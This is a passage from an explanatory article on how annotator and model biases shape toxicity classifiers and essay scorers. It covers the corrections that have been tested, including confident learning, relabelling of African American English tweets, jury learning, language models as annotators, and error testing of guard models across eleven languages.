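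Language models may also have absorbed teachers' habits from their training text. The Hechinger Report covers a 2026 Stanford study, led by Mei Tan, in which models gave different written feedback on identical essays depending on the student's stated race. Tan thinks the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit", since human teachers sometimes soften their criticism for students from certain backgrounds. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. The study also examined only comments, not scores.

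*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model that had received extra training on graded essays. The model scored 12,100 other essays from TOEFL, ETS's test of English, which were written by native speakers of 11 languages and already sorted into bands by proficiency. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of European languages and lower scores to native speakers of East Asian ones. The mix of essays in the extra training data did not explain the pattern.

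But each band covers a range of ability, so speakers of European languages may have written better essays than others in the same band. The paper says settling this would require ETS's original scores or a second, independent rating. If the difference is a bias, it runs in the opposite direction to e-rater's overly high scores for essays from China, so automated graders do not share a single bias that developers could correct for in advance.

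Adding training examples may reduce a system's bias even when nobody knows the cause. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, had language models write essays imitating students from particular racial and ethnic groups, then added these to a scoring system's training data. The added essays could reduce the scoring system's bias, although the language models were poor at identifying a student's race from an essay.

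## Which corrections work when tested?

In the most direct comparison, correcting labels reduced a toxicity classifier's bias against African American English (AAE) more than changing how the classifier trained, but about two-thirds of the gap between Black and white authors remained. Software that searches for wrong labels can find isolated mistakes but tends to miss mistakes that annotators share. Models that predict individual annotators' labels can follow a chosen group's views, though they do worse on people with unusual opinions. Language models are cheap annotators, but they often copy group differences. Any of these corrections can look better than it is if the developer counts only false positives.

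### Searching for wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so developers use software to pick out suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that compares the given labels with a model's predictions:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
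2. Calculate a threshold for each category, which is the average probability the model gives to that category across the examples labelled with it.
3. Look for examples where the model's probability for a different category reaches that category's threshold. If several categories qualify, take the most probable.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, remove the likeliest mistakes and train again.

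In symbols, the threshold for category *j* is

*t*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) Σ *p*(*j* | *x*),

where the sum covers the *n*ⱼ examples labelled *j*, and *p*(*j* | *x*) is the model's probability that example *x* belongs there. Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for "harmless" and 0.75 for "toxic". A post labelled "toxic" looks wrong if the model is at least 90% sure it is harmless, and a post labelled "harmless" looks wrong if the model is at least 75% sure it is toxic. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about one category than another.

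Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran the method on ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. Crowd workers then checked the flagged items, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. They confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average, implying that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of sketches.

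Those rates are minimums, because the workers checked only flagged items. For ImageNet, experts also checked 1,000 images that the software had passed. They found errors in 16% of these, compared with 41% of the flagged images they reviewed. Because the software had passed 89% of the images, it had missed most of the errors, and the true rate was nearer 20% than the 6% first reported. More than half of the missed errors were images that showed two categories, so their labels were incomplete rather than false. The method is still a good way to decide what to check first, since a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely as a passed one to have a wrong label. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

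#### Why shared errors escape

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true category:

P(*Ỹ* | *Y\**, *x*) = P(*Ỹ* | *Y\**).

Here *Ỹ* is the given label, *Y\** the true one and *x* the example. The assumption is reasonable if a tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, but it fails if annotators mislabel harmless posts in one dialect more often than other harmless posts.

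Suppose annotators wrongly label 80% of the harmless posts containing a certain dialect word as toxic. A model trained on those labels will give such posts about an 80% chance of being toxic. The method then accepts the wrong labels, because the model's 20% for "harmless" is far below the 90% threshold, and flags the correct ones, because its 80% for "toxic" is above the 75% threshold. If the developer removes the flagged posts, every remaining harmless post with that word will have the wrong label.

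Human review of the flagged posts would prevent this only if the reviewers understood the dialect. None of the ten test sets was about offensive language, so the study does not show how often this happens in practice.

Larger models may make shared errors harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image models using only the ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned some of the annotators' consistent mistakes. However, the researchers had used a model closely related to ResNet-18 to find the errors and suggest the corrections, which probably favoured ResNet-18.

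### Changing the labels or the training

Sap and colleagues never retrained a classifier on ratings from annotators who knew a tweet's dialect. Zhou, Sap and colleagues came closer in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which compared three kinds of correction on 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset.

In the first kind of correction, the researchers trained two models together, one of which saw only a tweet's estimated dialect. That model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which pushed the main model to rely on other features. They then discarded the dialect model. In the second kind, they kept only a third of the training tweets, such as those hardest for the classifier to label, on the theory that easy examples teach it shortcuts.

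The third changed labels. The researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the tweet "non-toxic". This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

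The table shows how often each classifier flagged AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless, and how often it flagged other tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
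| Trained with a dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 points |
| Third that simple models found least predictable | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 points |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both measures. Training on the hardest third of the examples did almost as well on harmless AAE tweets but hardly changed the gap between authors, so a developer who used only the first measure would have overrated it.

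Changing the training had side effects too. When the researchers used it to reduce a bias towards swear words, false positives on tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%. But overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, and false positives on tweets that neutrally named a minority rose from 10% to 14%.

The relabelling result is experimental evidence that labels contribute to a classifier's bias against AAE, but it has several weaknesses. GPT-3 often removed swearing along with the dialect, such as when it turned an obscene expression of approval into "like", so the new labels may partly reflect greater tolerance of swearing. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as harmless would also make a classifier more lenient towards AAE, and a control that did this would have shown how much the choice of tweets mattered. The classifier that judged the rewritten tweets was trained on the Founta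 labels, or on the same labels attached to translations, so it could repeat mistakes that annotators made in both dialects.

After relabelling, the classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets 1.5 times as often as white authors', down from 1.7 times. Some of the remaining gap could reflect real differences between the tweets. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their method on a real platform, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend using human translations and annotators who speak the dialect.

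### Predicting the people who disagree

Relabelling still gives each tweet only one label. Developers can instead keep every annotator's rating and train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* for toxicity ratings on a 0-to-4 scale. Their model used the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belonged to, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like.

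A moderator then chooses the make-up of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result. The jury can also vary with the subject, so that more women judge comments about women.

An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, and the new model's by 0.61. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, which removed most of the gap between those groups. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which fits the finding in *Annotators with Attitudes* that race alone is a weak predictor of how someone rates AAE.

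The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. These juries changed 13.6% of decisions on average, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. So the choice of jury matters, but the experiment did not test whether the new decisions were better or spared more harmless AAE posts.

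Methods of this kind may also be least accurate for the people they are meant to include. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people had given the same text a different rating. When this disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared length of the rating scale (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 3.3%), which is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

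Some of this may come from random clicking rather than a failure to predict minority opinions. Someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others, and no model can predict those clicks. The study was correlational and did not include Gordon's model, but it suggests that more ratings from the same dissenters may not be enough.

#### Who chooses the jury?

Someone still has to decide whose views count. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They claim that their method makes the choice of jurors visible, but they do not promise fair results. They propose that platforms publish the make-up of their juries so that users can object when a group is missing, as lawyers in American courts can object when jurors are excluded.

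The same objection applies to majority voting, where it is easier to overlook. The annotators in the toxicity dataset were 74% white, and nobody had chosen that proportion as the right one for every platform. A jury improves on this only if the person choosing it knows which characteristics matter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found that members of the same community often disagreed about reclaimed slurs, so reserving seats for that community would not settle how a platform should treat those slurs.

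### Replacing annotators with language models

Language models can label text cheaply, but they learned from text written by people and may have picked up their biases. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same messages in standard English and African American English (AAE). Eighteen of the models rated the AAE versions as toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 also judged AAE texts less professional, with an average gap of 77 points.

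The comparison used only 20 pairs of messages and 15 pairs of personal introductions, which the researcher built from a list of AAE features, so real AAE might produce smaller or larger gaps. In a separate audit, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that models gave the AAE and standard versions of a text different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs.

A test that uses names instead of dialect can miss this bias. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. But they all rated the writers of introductions in AAE as less hireable, by 31 points on average. Developers may have corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for.

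#### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A developer might ask the model to judge a post as a Black annotator would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 open models with ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness by 971 people. They compared the spread of a model's answers on a five-point scale with that of each group, using the score

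*s* = 1 − ¼ Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, for *k* = 1 to 4,

where *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of the model's and the group's ratings at or below point *k*. Identical ratings score 1. If everyone in the group chose 2 and the model always chose 3, the score would be 0.75.

When the models trained as assistants were not told to adopt an identity, their ratings best matched those of white, college-educated annotators. Asking these models to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from Black annotators' real ratings, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The offensiveness ratings in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest why.

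| Group | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Change in the models' rating when told to answer as that group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the models seemed to predict that women would find them more offensive. Black annotators' ratings did differ from the average, and the models exaggerated the difference. The models' starting point also mattered. On offensiveness, answers tended to get worse whenever an instruction raised the ratings, whichever group it named. Base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, improved on average for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this later training causes the problem.

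Other tests found uneven results. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that on three of its four datasets, models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models were generally less likely to label comments about gay people as hateful, while most were more likely to do so when the target was Jewish. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), small changes in the instructions altered how 17 models labelled Bangla hate speech, and larger models were not consistently more reliable.

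#### When the model beats a few people

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, present the best case for using models. They had models estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings by at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, and more accurate than one person's guess at what a group would think.

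This is a useful result because many datasets have only three to five labels per item, but the standard is not very high. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of *k* yes-or-no labels typically misses the true share by

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *k*),

which is 25 percentage points for four labels. More people would reduce the error, while asking the same model again helped little. Asking it to reason first could make its estimates worse.

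The two sets of results are compatible. Amin and colleagues' direct comparison with people covered gender, and the models studied by Occhipinti and colleagues matched men and women about equally well before receiving any instruction about identity; the large differences were by race. Amin and colleagues also say that developers still need people for rare or very specific groups, which usually have the fewest annotators.

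### Why false positives are not enough

A filter that never flags anything has no false positives but misses every threat. Developers who try to make a filter fairer to one group can move it toward this extreme. For example, they might raise the threshold for flagging a dialect so far that the filter stops wrongly removing its speakers' posts but also stops protecting those speakers from abuse.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in eleven languages for five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which check requests to chatbots. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, with at least 882 harmless sentences per language that resembled hate speech and about 140 hateful ones without slurs or swearing. Each guard model judged all the hateful sentences but, in most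 languages, only about 420 of the harmless ones.

The table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful sentences missed. The Hindi sentences were in Latin script, which many people use to write Hindi online.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
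| Small Qwen3Guard | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Large Qwen3Guard | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

Of the eleven languages, Hindi had the fewest false positives from the word list and all three guard models. The word list's Hindi entries matched nothing because they were in a different script. The guard models also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. Changing its threshold could reduce one of those errors only by increasing the other.

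Much of the difference in the toxicity classifier's errors between languages came from using the same threshold for each. The classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, it flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed more hate in French.

To compare the systems without depending on a threshold, the researchers measured how often each one ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one. They compared this with native speakers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the hateful sentences a person labelled correctly and the harmless ones they labelled correctly. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful.

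The larger Qwen3Guard did much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average ranking score of 0.81 compared with 0.65. In Arabic, the larger model scored only 0.59 compared with 0.55, and in Hindi both scored 0.54, close to guessing. A more capable model can therefore raise the average while serving some users no better than before.

All three researchers have an interest in the subject, because Sabadin and Harding founded and work for Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. They did not test the company's products, but they argue for its approach of judging messages by what they do instead of by their vocabulary. Their experiment shows that existing systems do badly, but it does not test whether this approach would do better. The sentences were also artificial, and the guard models were built for a different task.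 The researchers did not test whether labels caused the errors.

The two-sided test is still worth applying to other corrections. Zhou and colleagues reported false positives for AAE tweets but no separate figure for missed abuse in AAE, so relabelling may have made the system miss more abuse as well as flag fewer harmless tweets. The test needs many examples. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 sentences in each would show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and the worst by chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 10-point higher error rate in one language takes about 200 sentences per language for each type of error, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.
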